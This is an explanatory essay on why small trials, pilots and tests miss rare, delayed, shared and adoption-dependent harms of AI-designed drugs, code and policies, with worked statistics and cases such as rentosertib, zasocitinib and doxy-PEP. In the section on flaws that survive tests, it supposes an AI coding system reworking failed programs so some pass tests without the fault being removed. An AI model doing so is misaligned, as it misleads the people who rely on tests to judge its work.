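# Detecting harms of AI-designed drugs, code and policies that appear only with wide adoption

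## Harms that small tests miss, and what AI now designs

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI software chose the protein to target and designed the molecule that blocks it. In July 2026 the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced a final-stage trial in 320 patients over 52 weeks. If, hypothetically, the pill caused a fatal heart-rhythm disturbance in one patient in 2,000, or caused harm only in the third year, the trial would most likely end without a case.

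Developers and governments first test drugs, computer programs and public policies on a small scale, in clinical trials, test environments or pilot schemes. Some harms appear only after many people have adopted the drug, program or policy, or have lived with it for years. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. More recently, AI systems have begun to design some of the drugs, much of the code and, in a few cases, the policies.

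Even large drug trials are small compared with the millions of people who may take a drug if it succeeds. According to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, phase 1 trials enroll 20 to 100 people, phase 2 trials up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials 300 to 3,000 over one to four years.

### Four ways a harm escapes

A *rare harm* affects each user independently, with a probability too small to show in a trial. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000, and its maker withdrew it in 1999, about a year after launch. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, some of them because of a software fault that appeared only when an operator corrected the settings very quickly. In policy, a benefits rule could wrongly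 cut off the one household in 10,000 whose wages arrive twice in a month.

A *delayed harm* takes longer to appear than the trial or release stage lasts. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from the 1940s on. In 1971 physicians in Boston linked it to a vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens and early twenties. In 2015 the US aviation regulator warned that the Boeing 787 could lose electrical power if its generator control units ran for 248 days without a restart, because a software counter would overflow. A two-year pilot of a pension reform gives almost no evidence about who will be poor at seventy.

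A *shared flaw* is one defect present in many copies or products, so that many users can fail at the same time. A small test can estimate the average failure rate correctly and still miss this risk. If a million computers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, about 10,000 break down, scattered over the year, and technicians cope. If all the machines carry the same defect, the same 1% can mean that in one year out of a hundred, all of them fail on the same morning. Nobody could tell these two situations apart from a pilot on fifty computers. In 2018 regulators found a probable carcinogen in the blood-pressure drug valsartan, and many brands had it because they bought their active ingredient from the same factories. Heartbleed, a single coding error in a widely used encryption library, exposed hundreds of thousands of websites in 2014. Drafting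 mistakes in a model ordinance likewise spread to the towns that copy it.

An *adoption-dependent harm* is one whose size for each person depends on the share of others who have adopted. One patient's course of antibiotics barely affects how well the drug works, but a whole country's use breeds resistant bacteria, which then infect people who never took it. Statisticians call such an effect on other people *interference*; a plainer word is *spillover*. A navigation app can save one driver five minutes by suggesting a quiet side street, but the street jams if the app sends everyone there. A rent subsidy for 200 households doesn't change a city's rents, but if every tenant gets it, landlords may raise them.

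A bigger trial helps detect rare harms, and a longer one helps detect delayed harms. Neither does much to detect harms that depend on wide adoption while the participants are only a small fraction of the population, because the conditions that cause those harms do not exist yet.

Whatever a trial's size and length, its participants may differ from later users. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial takes patients over 40 with a confirmed diagnosis and restricted lung volume, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), and all 47 of its centres are in China. Patients elsewhere differ in their genes, their diets and the other medicines they take. Similarly, enthusiasts who try software before its general release may differ from the public, and towns that volunteer for a government's policy pilot may differ from other towns.

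People designed all the drugs, programs and policies in these examples except rentosertib. Most of the evidence on hidden harms has the same limitation, because few AI-designed products other than software have reached many users yet.

### What counts as AI-designed

An *AI-designed intervention* is a drug, a piece of code or a policy whose content an AI system largely produced or chose. The definition leaves out AI systems that are themselves the product, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions or a model that reads scans. A chatbot generates new output for every user, and its maker may change it at any time. An AI-designed drug stays the same once it has been designed, so doctors can study its harms with the methods they already use for other drugs. An AI-written payroll program likewise runs with no AI inside it.

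It can be hard to judge whether AI "largely" designed a drug, but rentosertib clearly qualifies. Insilico's program PandaOmics combined data from scarred tissue with the scientific literature and ranked a little-explored protein, TNIK, as the top target. A second program, Chemistry42, generated and refined the molecule. The law firm Steptoe points out that the company's two patents on the drug name only human inventors. But a US appeals court held in 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, that an inventor must be a natural person, so the names on a patent are weak evidence of who or what designed the drug.

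Zasocitinib is the candidate closest to the market, and it is hard to say whether AI designed it. It is a psoriasis pill that the biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and the Japanese drug maker Takeda now owns. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda vice president Graham Heap said that Nimbus chemists worked with the software company Schrödinger, whose "AI assisted design" let them check far more compounds for fit against the enzyme they wanted to block. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, using both machine learning and physics-based simulation. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, has distanced himself from talk of a first AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI quotes him as saying that this is "not the term I would use" for the molecule, which dates from 2020. IntuitionLabs, a firm that sells AI services to drug companies, traces the molecule to free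 energy perturbation, a physics calculation of how a small chemical change affects the strength of binding. That work began around 2016, on a target that other researchers had already validated.

Zasocitinib is a doubtful case of AI design under the definition above. Chemists designed the candidate molecules and used software to score them, and much of the scoring relied on physics equations rather than machine learning. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that its developer, Generate Biomedicines, describes as "optimized using AI", falls somewhere between zasocitinib and rentosertib.

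The definition matters because testing whether AI-designed drugs do more hidden harm than others requires deciding which drugs to count, and official records are little help. The FDA does not classify drugs by AI use. Patent applicants need not disclose how they found a compound, so the study discussed in *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, had to start from companies that market themselves as AI drug developers. A count built this way depends on which companies saw a commercial benefit in the label.

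### How far AI designs have spread

In autumn 2026, no drug that observers generally count as AI-designed had full US approval. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved that year by 9 October, and neither zasocitinib nor rentosertib is among them.

Zasocitinib could change that soon, if it counts as AI-designed. The FDA is giving it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients. Some analysts predict peak sales of $5 billion a year if the drug is also approved for other diseases, so the number of people taking it could quickly exceed the number in the trials.

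Rentosertib is years behind. In the earlier phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among those on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on placebo. Side effects were about as frequent in every group. The result is encouraging, but the trial provides very little safety data. The first phase 3 patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

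Many more drugs are behind these in development. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference analysis that counted 117 "AI-enabled" treatments from 63 companies in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1. "AI-enabled" is a looser term than "AI-designed", so presumably fewer would meet the stricter definition. Several early candidates have dropped out. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that took about 12 months to design, completed phase 1 with a favourable safety record, but its developers had abandoned it by 2022, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS also got no further than an early trial.

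AI-designed code has already reached people on a large scale. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed, and AI's share of programming has grown a great deal since. Software also has no wait comparable to the one for drugs, so a company can release an AI-written change to its users the day a model produces it. If AI design brings hidden harms of its own, software is the most likely place to find them first.

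There is less evidence of AI designing policies than of it designing drugs or code. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. The councillor who had asked for the draft revealed this afterwards. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a government office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. But a model that words a rule after a minister has settled its substance has not designed the policy in the sense used here, and governments seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell whether a model chose the substance or only drafted the text.

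### Is AI design a special risk?

The obvious worry is that AI speeds up design. Insilico reports that it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to arrive at a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and it has named 31 such candidates so far. If more designs reach the market, the same safety staff will have more hidden harms to find, even if the risk per product stays the same.

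Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, expect that as drug discovery speeds up, companies will ask for shorter or smaller trials, and in some cases for no traditional efficacy trial. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, they accept lighter evidence where little uncertainty remains, as with near copies of existing biological medicines. They insist on a real trial for a new kind of drug against a target that nobody has validated in humans, and they want monitoring to continue after approval.

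So far the pressure has not visibly affected Insilico's own programme. The phase 3 trial of rentosertib is randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled, a design that Clinical Research News called surprisingly traditional. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once a candidate exists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

A separate concern is that AI designs from the same source can share flaws. When thousands of programmers ask the same model for a login page, an error the model tends to make can end up in thousands of login pages, while each company's testers see at most one isolated bug. The result would be a *monoculture*, in which many users depend on the same product, component or design source. Researchers have begun to measure how similar AI-written code is. The argument is more speculative for drugs. Insilico's candidates come from one platform, so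 a flaw in its predictions could recur from molecule to molecule, but each molecule has to get through its own trials, and drugs that act on different proteins need not fail together.

Selection can also make a drug candidate look safer than it is. When a program scores a very large number of candidate molecules on predicted safety, each score is the true safety plus some error, and the top candidate wins partly because it is safe and partly because its error happens to be favourable. If true safety and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances *T* and *E*, a candidate with score *s* has an expected true safety of *s* × *T* / (*T* + *E*). If the variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is, on average, error. Scoring more candidates tends to raise the winning score, and the expected error rises with it. Human chemists face the same problem,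 but they cannot score nearly as many candidates.

Zasocitinib illustrates how a drug's performance against a design target can differ from its benefit to patients. In the laboratory, it bound its intended enzyme 1.7 million times more strongly than a related enzyme that its designers wanted to avoid. For deucravacitinib, a rival already on sale, the ratio was 87. Heap himself cautioned that such experiments may not show what happens in the body. In the head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, against 14% on deucravacitinib. This clinical advantage is real, but it is nothing like the laboratory difference, and the two measures are not comparable.

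Tuning can extend beyond laboratory tests to clinical trials. Insilico also uses software to predict and improve the results of its trials, though this may only mean choosing a good dose. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that AI drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in phase 1 and that the advantage might not last in later trials. Designs tuned to early tests would produce that pattern, but so would several innocent explanations, and the comparison covers few AI drugs.

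One objection to these concerns is that a finished molecule or program faces the same tests whoever designed it. Epstein and Niazi write that FDA approval "is not a prize for ingenuity", and the standard is no stricter for drugs designed by AI. A compound's effect on the liver depends on its structure, not on how it was designed. AI design might even reduce hidden harm, since a drug that binds only its target should have fewer unintended effects, as Takeda hopes will be true of zasocitinib.

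The reply is sound for every harm that the tests can detect, but weaker for the others. A test that cannot detect a harm passes harmful designs about as often as harmless ones, so the harm will be roughly as common among approved products as among the designs tested. AI could make it more or less common, and nobody can measure which until an AI-designed drug has been on the market for a while. The reply also assumes that somebody runs the tests. The FDA requires trials of every new drug, but most software needs no regulator's permission before release, and a city council can pass an ordinance without a pilot.

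## How many users and how much time it takes to see a rare or delayed harm

Even if nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm, the trial gives a likely upper limit on the risk of that harm. If each user independently runs the same small risk *p*, the chance that all *n* users avoid the harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher risk would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

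This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, and limited it to groups of more than 30. Each group in rentosertib's phase 2a trial had about 18 people. If none of 18 patients had a side effect, it could still affect up to 15% of users by the exact formula, or 17% by the rule of three.

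The *n* in the rule counts independent chances to fail. Running a program a thousand times on the same input usually counts as one test. A million varied, realistic requests without a failure would lower the limit to three per million. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily.

### What the zasocitinib trials can rule out

Takeda's head of research cited results from "nearly 3,000 patients", pharmaphorum reported, but many of those trial participants were not taking zasocitinib. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, gives the sizes of three phase 3 trials as 693, 1,108 and 606. In the smallest, which compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, 301 people took zasocitinib for 16 weeks. The other two also had groups on placebo and on apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. A European trial record, CTIS's *A Phase 3 Study to Evaluate the Efficacy,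 Safety, and Tolerability*, shows that the 693-patient trial assigned participants 3:1:1 to zasocitinib, placebo and apremilast. About 416 people in that trial were therefore on zasocitinib.

Sources disagree about how the largest trial split participants between its groups. CTIS gives 3:1:1 again, while MarketBeat's *Takeda Pharmaceutical Showcases Strong Phase III Psoriasis Data for Zasocitinib*, an automated summary of a company presentation, gives 2:1:1. The published results fit 2:1:1 better. Takeda (2026) reports that 1.1% of the placebo group had completely clear skin at week 16. A 2:1:1 split would have put about 277 people on placebo, and three of 277 is 1.1%. A 3:1:1 split would have put about 222 on placebo, and no whole number of people out of 222 rounds to 1.1%. So about 554 people in this trial started on zasocitinib, and about 1,270 across all three trials.

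More people have taken the drug since then, because a long-term study is giving it to new patients and to participants from the earlier trials. Even so, 3,000 is a high, rounded estimate of how many people have taken it.

| People exposed, with no case seen | Highest risk still plausible | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1% |
| 1,270 | 1 in 420 | 12% |
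| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

If a million people took a drug with a 1-in-10,000 risk of a particular harm, about 100 of them would suffer it. A trial programme that gave the drug to 3,000 people would have about a three-in-four chance of including no cases.

Regulators accept that trials before approval may not characterise rare harms. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still lists as current, is an international guideline on how many people should take a long-term medicine before approval. The expected total is about 1,500 people, and trials are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. The guideline covers only diseases that do not threaten life, so it applies to psoriasis but not to the lung disease that rentosertib treats.

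Trials are much better at catching common harms. In the two placebo-controlled zasocitinib trials, Takeda reports serious adverse events by week 16 in 3.0% of patients on the drug, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. With the group sizes estimated above, that is about 29 people on zasocitinib and at most four on placebo. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But the category combines many kinds of event (mostly infections, according to MarketBeat), and Takeda says it found no new safety signals.

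Treating the upper limit of 3/*n* as an estimate of the risk can mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose none of ten different harms appeared in 3,000 people. Each harm has a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the ten limits add up to 1 in 100. But the rule also applies to all ten harms together, so the limit on their combined risk is still 1 in 1,000.

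*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for starting from what is already known. Suppose related drugs have harmed about 1 user in 10,000, and that this knowledge gets the same weight as seeing one case among 10,000 people. Observing another 3,000 people without a case would lower the estimate only to 1 in 13,000. The record of an AI-designed drug's chemical relatives can supply such a starting point, but no comparable record exists for AI-designed drugs as a group.

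### Harms that also happen without the drug

So far we have assumed that a single case is enough to reveal the harm. That is nearly true of a cancer almost unknown in young women, which is why a small cluster of patients could implicate diethylstilbestrol. But heart attacks also happen to people who never took the drug, at some *background rate*, so investigators have to show that users have them more often than non-users.

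The number of people this takes follows from a standard formula. If the harm strikes a fraction *p*₁ of the untreated and *p*₂ of the treated, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The 1.96 holds the rate of false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 sets the *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at 80%. If a drug doubles a risk from 1 to 2 per 1,000, the formula gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. With no background, the same extra risk would show itself at least once among 3,000 users 95% of the time.

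The more common an event is without the drug, the harder it is to detect the drug's contribution. An increase from 10 to 11 per 1,000 causes as many extra cases as an increase from 1 to 2, but detecting it takes about 163,000 people per group instead of 23,500. Investigators also seldom know in advance which harm to look for. If they check 100 possible harms and want to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, they need a stricter threshold for each one, which raises the 23,500 to roughly 56,000.

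All of this assumes a comparison group. According to the ICH guideline, a placebo group shows the background rate directly, while a comparison with another active drug does not. Without any control group, it is harder to tell what caused an event. The comparison of zasocitinib with deucravacitinib had no placebo group. The long-term study has no control group, and everyone in it knows they are taking zasocitinib, so the longest safety data on the drug will also be the hardest to interpret.

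### Why more people cannot replace more time

Researchers often measure total exposure in patient-years. Three thousand people treated for 16 weeks make about 920 patient-years, the same as 920 people treated for a year. The two groups are interchangeable only if the risk stays constant from the first week on.

The chance of seeing at least one case of a harm in a trial of *n* people lasting a time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*n* × *H*(*t*)), where *H*(*t*) is one person's accumulated risk by time *t*. Recruiting more people raises *n* but not *H*(*t*). If the harm cannot begin before the third year, *H*(*t*) is zero throughout a one-year trial, so no cases will appear however many people take part.

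Most delayed harms probably build up more gradually than that, but short trials can be nearly as bad at detecting them. If the accumulated risk grows with the fourth power of time and reaches 1% after ten years, it is only one in a million after one year. (The risk of some cancers grows with length of exposure in roughly this way.) A one-year trial would then need 3 million people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, while a ten-year trial would need 300.

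To detect delayed harms, the ICH guideline recommends treating 300 to 600 people for six months and at least 100 for a year. This is based on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 people treated for a year has a given serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%. This is the rule of three with *n* = 100. The guideline describes the choice of 100 as largely a matter of judgement.

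Zasocitinib comfortably exceeds these minimums. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that its two placebo-controlled trials lasted 52 and 60 weeks. Some patients in the longer trial switched to placebo at week 40, so roughly 800 people could have taken the drug for a full year, not counting dropouts. Even if none of them had a particular serious harm, it could still affect 1 in 270 users in the first year, and the trials give no direct evidence about harms in the fifth year.

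The guideline calls for more or longer data when related drugs have caused late harms, and zasocitinib arguably qualifies. Its target, TYK2, belongs to the JAK family of enzymes. Regulators have warned that drugs targeting other JAK enzymes raise the risk of cancer, blood clots, serious infections and major heart problems. The trials' entry rules referred to these warnings and required investigators in Europe to justify enrolling anyone over 65 or with a long history of smoking. Takeda says zasocitinib barely affects the other JAK enzymes and may avoid the risks of drugs that target them. That is a reasonable prediction from laboratory data, but only long-term use can test it.

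Takeda has started collecting that evidence. CTIS's *A Phase 3, Multicenter, Open-Label Study to Evaluate the Long-term Safety* lists 2,027 planned participants, who can stay on zasocitinib for up to 156 weeks after their first year or their earlier trial. But the first European phase 3 patients started only in April 2024, so hardly anyone will have taken the drug for much more than three years when the FDA decides in March 2027.

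### Flaws that survive the tests

AI systems can produce far more candidate designs than people can, and developers put them all through the same tests. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 designs, 3,000 have a flaw that the tests cover and 200 have a hidden flaw, meaning one that no test covers. The two kinds occur independently. The tests catch 95% of the flaws they cover, so about 7,150 designs pass, including 150 with a covered flaw and 143 with a hidden one. Hidden flaws rise from a sixteenth of all flaws before testing to nearly half afterwards. A second, equally effective round of the same kind of tests leaves seven or eight covered flaws and 140 hidden ones.

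After testing, the share of designs with a hidden flaw is still 2%. But nearly all the remaining danger now comes from flaws the tests do not cover, so running the same tests again gives very little reassurance.

The problem gets worse if the designer repairs the failures and resubmits them. Suppose an AI coding system reworks the 2,850 failed programs until they pass, and one repair in ten satisfies the test without removing the fault. That adds 285 hidden flaws to the original 200. All 10,000 programs now pass, and about 5% of them have a hidden flaw instead of 2%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but hidden flaws can build up this way whenever a designer can see the test results and easily try again.

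The argument fails when detectable and hidden flaws have a common cause. Suppose 180 of the 200 hidden flaws are in designs that also have a detectable one, perhaps because carelessly written code tends to have both kinds. The first round of tests then removes most of the hidden flaws too, and only 29 of the 7,150 remaining designs have one, or 0.4%. The argument is also weaker when somebody applies a test that the designer has never seen.

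For that reason it applies less to drugs than to software. A program can revise a molecule thousands of times against a model that predicts liver damage, but nobody can run a phase 3 trial thousands of times, so the trial is still a fairly independent check. Code often gets no such check before release, because its author has already revised it to pass the same tests used to approve it.

### Fast and slow expansion

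Some harms will be discovered only in general use, and the number of people harmed depends partly on how quickly use grows. Suppose 50,000 people a week start using a product that soon harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or five people a week. Suppose also that five cases are enough to justify an alarm, but that reports take eight weeks to arrive and be recognised as a pattern. (Real monitoring systems set the threshold more carefully because they check the data repeatedly.) In those eight weeks another 400,000 people start using the product and about 40 of them are harmed, which brings the total to about 45.

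At 5,000 new users a week, the same five cases take ten weeks to accumulate, and only four more people are harmed during the lag, for a total of nine. In general, the total is about *k* + *r* × *v* × *L*, where *k* is the number of cases needed for an alarm, *r* the risk, *v* the number of new users per week and *L* the lag in weeks. Slower expansion and faster reporting both shrink only the second term, but faster reporting does so without keeping the product from anyone. In the faster rollout, cutting the lag from eight weeks to two reduces the number harmed during the lag from 40 to 10.

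Faster reporting barely helps with a delayed harm. If the same harm takes two years to develop, 5.2 million people will have started using the product before the earliest users fall ill, and about 520 of them will develop the harm unless stopping the product prevents it.

Few medicines for chronic diseases gain anywhere near 50,000 users a week. According to MarketBeat's summary, Takeda expects the number of Americans on advanced psoriasis pills to grow from about 100,000 to 300,000 over the next decade. Even if zasocitinib accounted for all of that growth, it would gain fewer than 400 users a week. The eight-week lag would add less than one expected case. But the drug would take two and a half years to reach 50,000 users, the number among whom five cases could be expected, so most of the delay would come from waiting for enough cases. A rate of 50,000 a week is closer to that of a vaccination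 campaign, and many software updates spread much faster.

Holding a product back also does harm if the product works. In the 1970s critics of the FDA, including the pharmacologist William Wardell, called this harm the *drug lag*. Suppose a drug prevents one death per 1,000 users per year, beyond what existing treatments achieve, and has a hidden harm that is also fatal but avoidable once doctors know about it. Over the 18 weeks that the slow release needs to reach its alarm, patients receive about 140,000 fewer patient-years of treatment than they would under the fast one. The slow release therefore prevents 36 deaths from the hidden harm but leads to about 140 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

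The case for fast release is even stronger when nobody yet knows whether the drug has a hidden harm. Slow release leads to those 140 deaths whenever the drug is good, but prevents the 36 only when the harm exists. If one drug in ten has such a harm, slow release prevents an average of 3.6 deaths per drug. It also delays discovery of the harm, from week 9 to week 18 in this example, because people learn about the harm only by using the drug. Officials have a reason to err towards caution, though, because the families of people a drug killed know whom to blame, while almost nobody can tell that a relative would have lived had the drug arrived sooner.

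This is a good argument for a drug that saves lives when nothing else does, but it depends heavily on how much better the drug is than the best alternative. Zasocitinib's advantage over deucravacitinib matters to people with psoriasis, but they can take other medicines in the meantime, and an 18-week delay will rarely lead to a death.

The argument also holds only if cases arrive one at a time, so that a warning after the first few can protect everyone else. A shared flaw may make a million computers fail on the same morning, too late for a warning to help any of them. Expanding slowly usually does little harm with routine software updates, because users can wait a week. Urgent security fixes are the exception, because attackers can exploit the old flaw until the new version is released.

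## Theory of harms that depend on how many people adopt

The calculations so far have assumed that users' risks are independent. A shared flaw breaks that assumption by making users fail together, even though each person's chance of failure is the same with ten users or ten million. A spillover breaks it because each person's outcome changes as other people adopt.

### Failures that arrive together

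Suppose *n* firms run the same AI-written payroll program, and each has a probability *p* of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is *np*, whether or not the failures are connected. The connection changes how much the number varies from year to year. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together. Each firm adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total, and its link with each of the other *n* − 1 firms adds *r* times that amount. The variance is therefore

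*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 firms and *p* = 1%, the expected number of failures is ten a year, whatever *r* is. If *r* = 0, the standard deviation is about 3, so most years have between 4 and 16 failures. If *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Even this small correlation has a large effect because the formula multiplies *r* by 999.

The number of failures cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of ten has to come from occasional very bad years. The formula doesn't show how bad those years are. The firms might fail independently in nine years out of ten and either all fail or all survive in the tenth, in which case all 1,000 fail together about once in a thousand years. Or there might be no failures in ten years out of eleven and about 109 in the other. Both patterns have *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.1, but a regulator would prepare for them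 very differently.

A pilot in ten firms cannot estimate *r*. If failures are independent, 90.4% of such pilots will have no failures in a year. With *r* = 0.1 and the all-or-nothing pattern, 91.3% will have none. The evidence about *r* comes from firms that fail together, and ten firms make only 45 pairs. The expected number of pairs that fail together is 0.005 if *r* = 0 and 0.05 if *r* = 0.1, so at least 19 pilots in 20 will have no joint failure either way. Even after the full rollout, watching a thousand firms for a year gives a thousand observations of whether a firm fails but only one of whatever makes firms fail together.

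Insurers care about *r* because they rely on losses averaging out. If failures are independent, the share of customers who claim in a year becomes more predictable as the insurer signs up more of them. If failures are correlated, the variance of that share never falls below *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), however many customers there are. Banks can hit a similar limit when they all diversify into the same assets. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes the problem for firms that depend on the same cloud service, and cites Böhme and Kataria's 2006 argument that correlation across firms affects what insurers charge and whether they offer cover. Cloud services rely on one another, so engineers may have to trace a chain of dependencies to explain an outage. Two firms that bought from different vendors may still depend on the same component further down the chain. Tracing those chains in advance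 is a more promising way to find a shared flaw than waiting for enough joint failures to estimate *r*.

AI design adds another possible link, the data that a model learned from. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when several models trained on one dataset will all get the same case wrong. If the error comes from random choices during training, retraining on the same data can remove it. But if the data contain no example of some rare group, every model may fail on that group, and only more data will help. For a group that makes up a fraction *f* of the population, a sample of *m* examples misses it entirely with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The rule of three comes from the same expression, so a training set can miss a rare case for the same reason a drug trial does.

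The theorems of Cohen and colleagues are about models that sort cases into two classes, so they apply to code only by analogy. The analogy suggests that asking one model for three versions of a program and comparing them could miss faults that the versions share. Suppose a version has a 10% chance of mishandling some rare input. Three versions from independently trained models would all mishandle it one time in 1,000. If the fault comes from a gap in the training data, three versions from the same model could all mishandle it one time in ten. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

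### What a pilot compares

With spillovers, a person's average outcome *Y*(*a*, *s*) depends on whether that person has adopted (*a* = 1) or not (*a* = 0) and on the share *s* of everyone who has adopted. A small pilot estimates *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0), the gain from adopting when almost nobody else has. Before a general rollout, a government needs to know *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), which compares everyone adopting with nobody adopting. These quantities differ by *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0), the change in an adopter's outcome when everyone else adopts too, and the pilot contains no data on that change.

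Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies. An AI-designed programme coaches ten of the seekers, and eight of them find work. The other 90 compete for the remaining 32 jobs, so about 36% of them succeed. With 80% of the coached group employed against 36% of the others, the pilot makes the programme look very effective. But 40 people have jobs, as many as without the programme, and coaching everyone would still leave 40% employed.

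| Seekers coached | Employed among the coached | Employed among the rest | Employed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 36% | 40% |
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | – | 40% |

The row for 50 assumes that coached seekers keep their 80% success rate for as long as the vacancies last. The measured benefit then grows from 44 percentage points to 80 as the programme expands, while the real benefit stays at zero. Even in the pilot, about 4 of the 44 points came from the programme lowering the uncoached seekers' chances, which would have been 40% without it. Running the same pilot in a town a hundred times larger would nearly remove that distortion, because ten coached people hardly affect 9,990 others, but it still wouldn't show what happens when everyone is coached.

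The result holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. If coaching makes people more productive, or fills vacancies that would have stayed open, employers may hire more people, and then some of the gain will remain. We can't work out how much from theory, but researchers can estimate it with experiments that vary the share of people coached.

### Antibiotics

In the job example, adopters look much better off than everyone else, but the total benefit is zero. Antibiotics can cause a large total harm with hardly any difference between users and non-users.

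*Antimicrobial Use and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Lipsitch and Samore, 2002) explains how an antibiotic can make resistance more common in a population while only slightly raising, or even lowering, the treated patient's own chance of carrying a resistant strain. In tuberculosis, the harm does show up in the treated patient, because a single mutation can make the bacteria resistant to a drug. A badly treated patient may develop a resistant infection and then pass it on. Many other bacteria, including MRSA (a staphylococcus that resists methicillin and related drugs), become resistant by acquiring genes, which seldom happens inside one patient during treatment. A successful course of antibiotics clears the patient's susceptible bacteria, so the patient can no longer pass them on. Because susceptible and resistant strains compete for people to live in, the resistant strains then become more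 common among everyone else. The better the drug clears susceptible bacteria, the larger this effect.

Now let *Y* be the chance of carrying resistant bacteria. The difference between treated and untreated people, *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*), can be close to zero at every level of use, even if an untreated person's chance is far higher when everyone else is treated, *Y*(0, 1), than when no one is, *Y*(0, 0). A trial that compares treated with untreated people would then find almost no harm, however many people it enrolled.

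Something like this may have happened in DOXYVAC, a French trial of doxy-PEP, which is a dose of the antibiotic doxycycline taken within 72 hours of unprotected sex to prevent infection. The investigators concluded that doxy-PEP did not select for MRSA, because carriage was no higher in the treated group than in the comparison group. But *Where we stand on doxyPEP depends on where we sit* (Vanbaelen, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points to a reanalysis in which carriage rose from 2% to 12% in the treated group and, after a delay, from 2% to 10% in the comparison group. Members of the two groups were in contact, so resistant bacteria could have passed between them. The trial cannot rule out that something unrelated to it raised carriage in both groups.

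The evidence from general use is more troubling. CIDRAP's *Study shows doxyPEP's diminished effectiveness against gonorrhea* reports on 26,582 patients in southern California. Doxy-PEP's effectiveness against gonorrhoea fell from 42.3% in early 2023, when the state began recommending it, to −15% by mid-2025. Meanwhile, tetM, a gene that makes gonorrhoea highly resistant to doxycycline, spread quickly. The drug still gave some protection when 20% to 30% of samples carried the gene, but none once about half did. It remained more than 60% effective against chlamydia and syphilis over the whole study. The study does not prove that doxy-PEP spread the gene, because doctors were also prescribing more doxycycline to treat chlamydia and some patients had started taking doxy-PEP before it was officially recommended.

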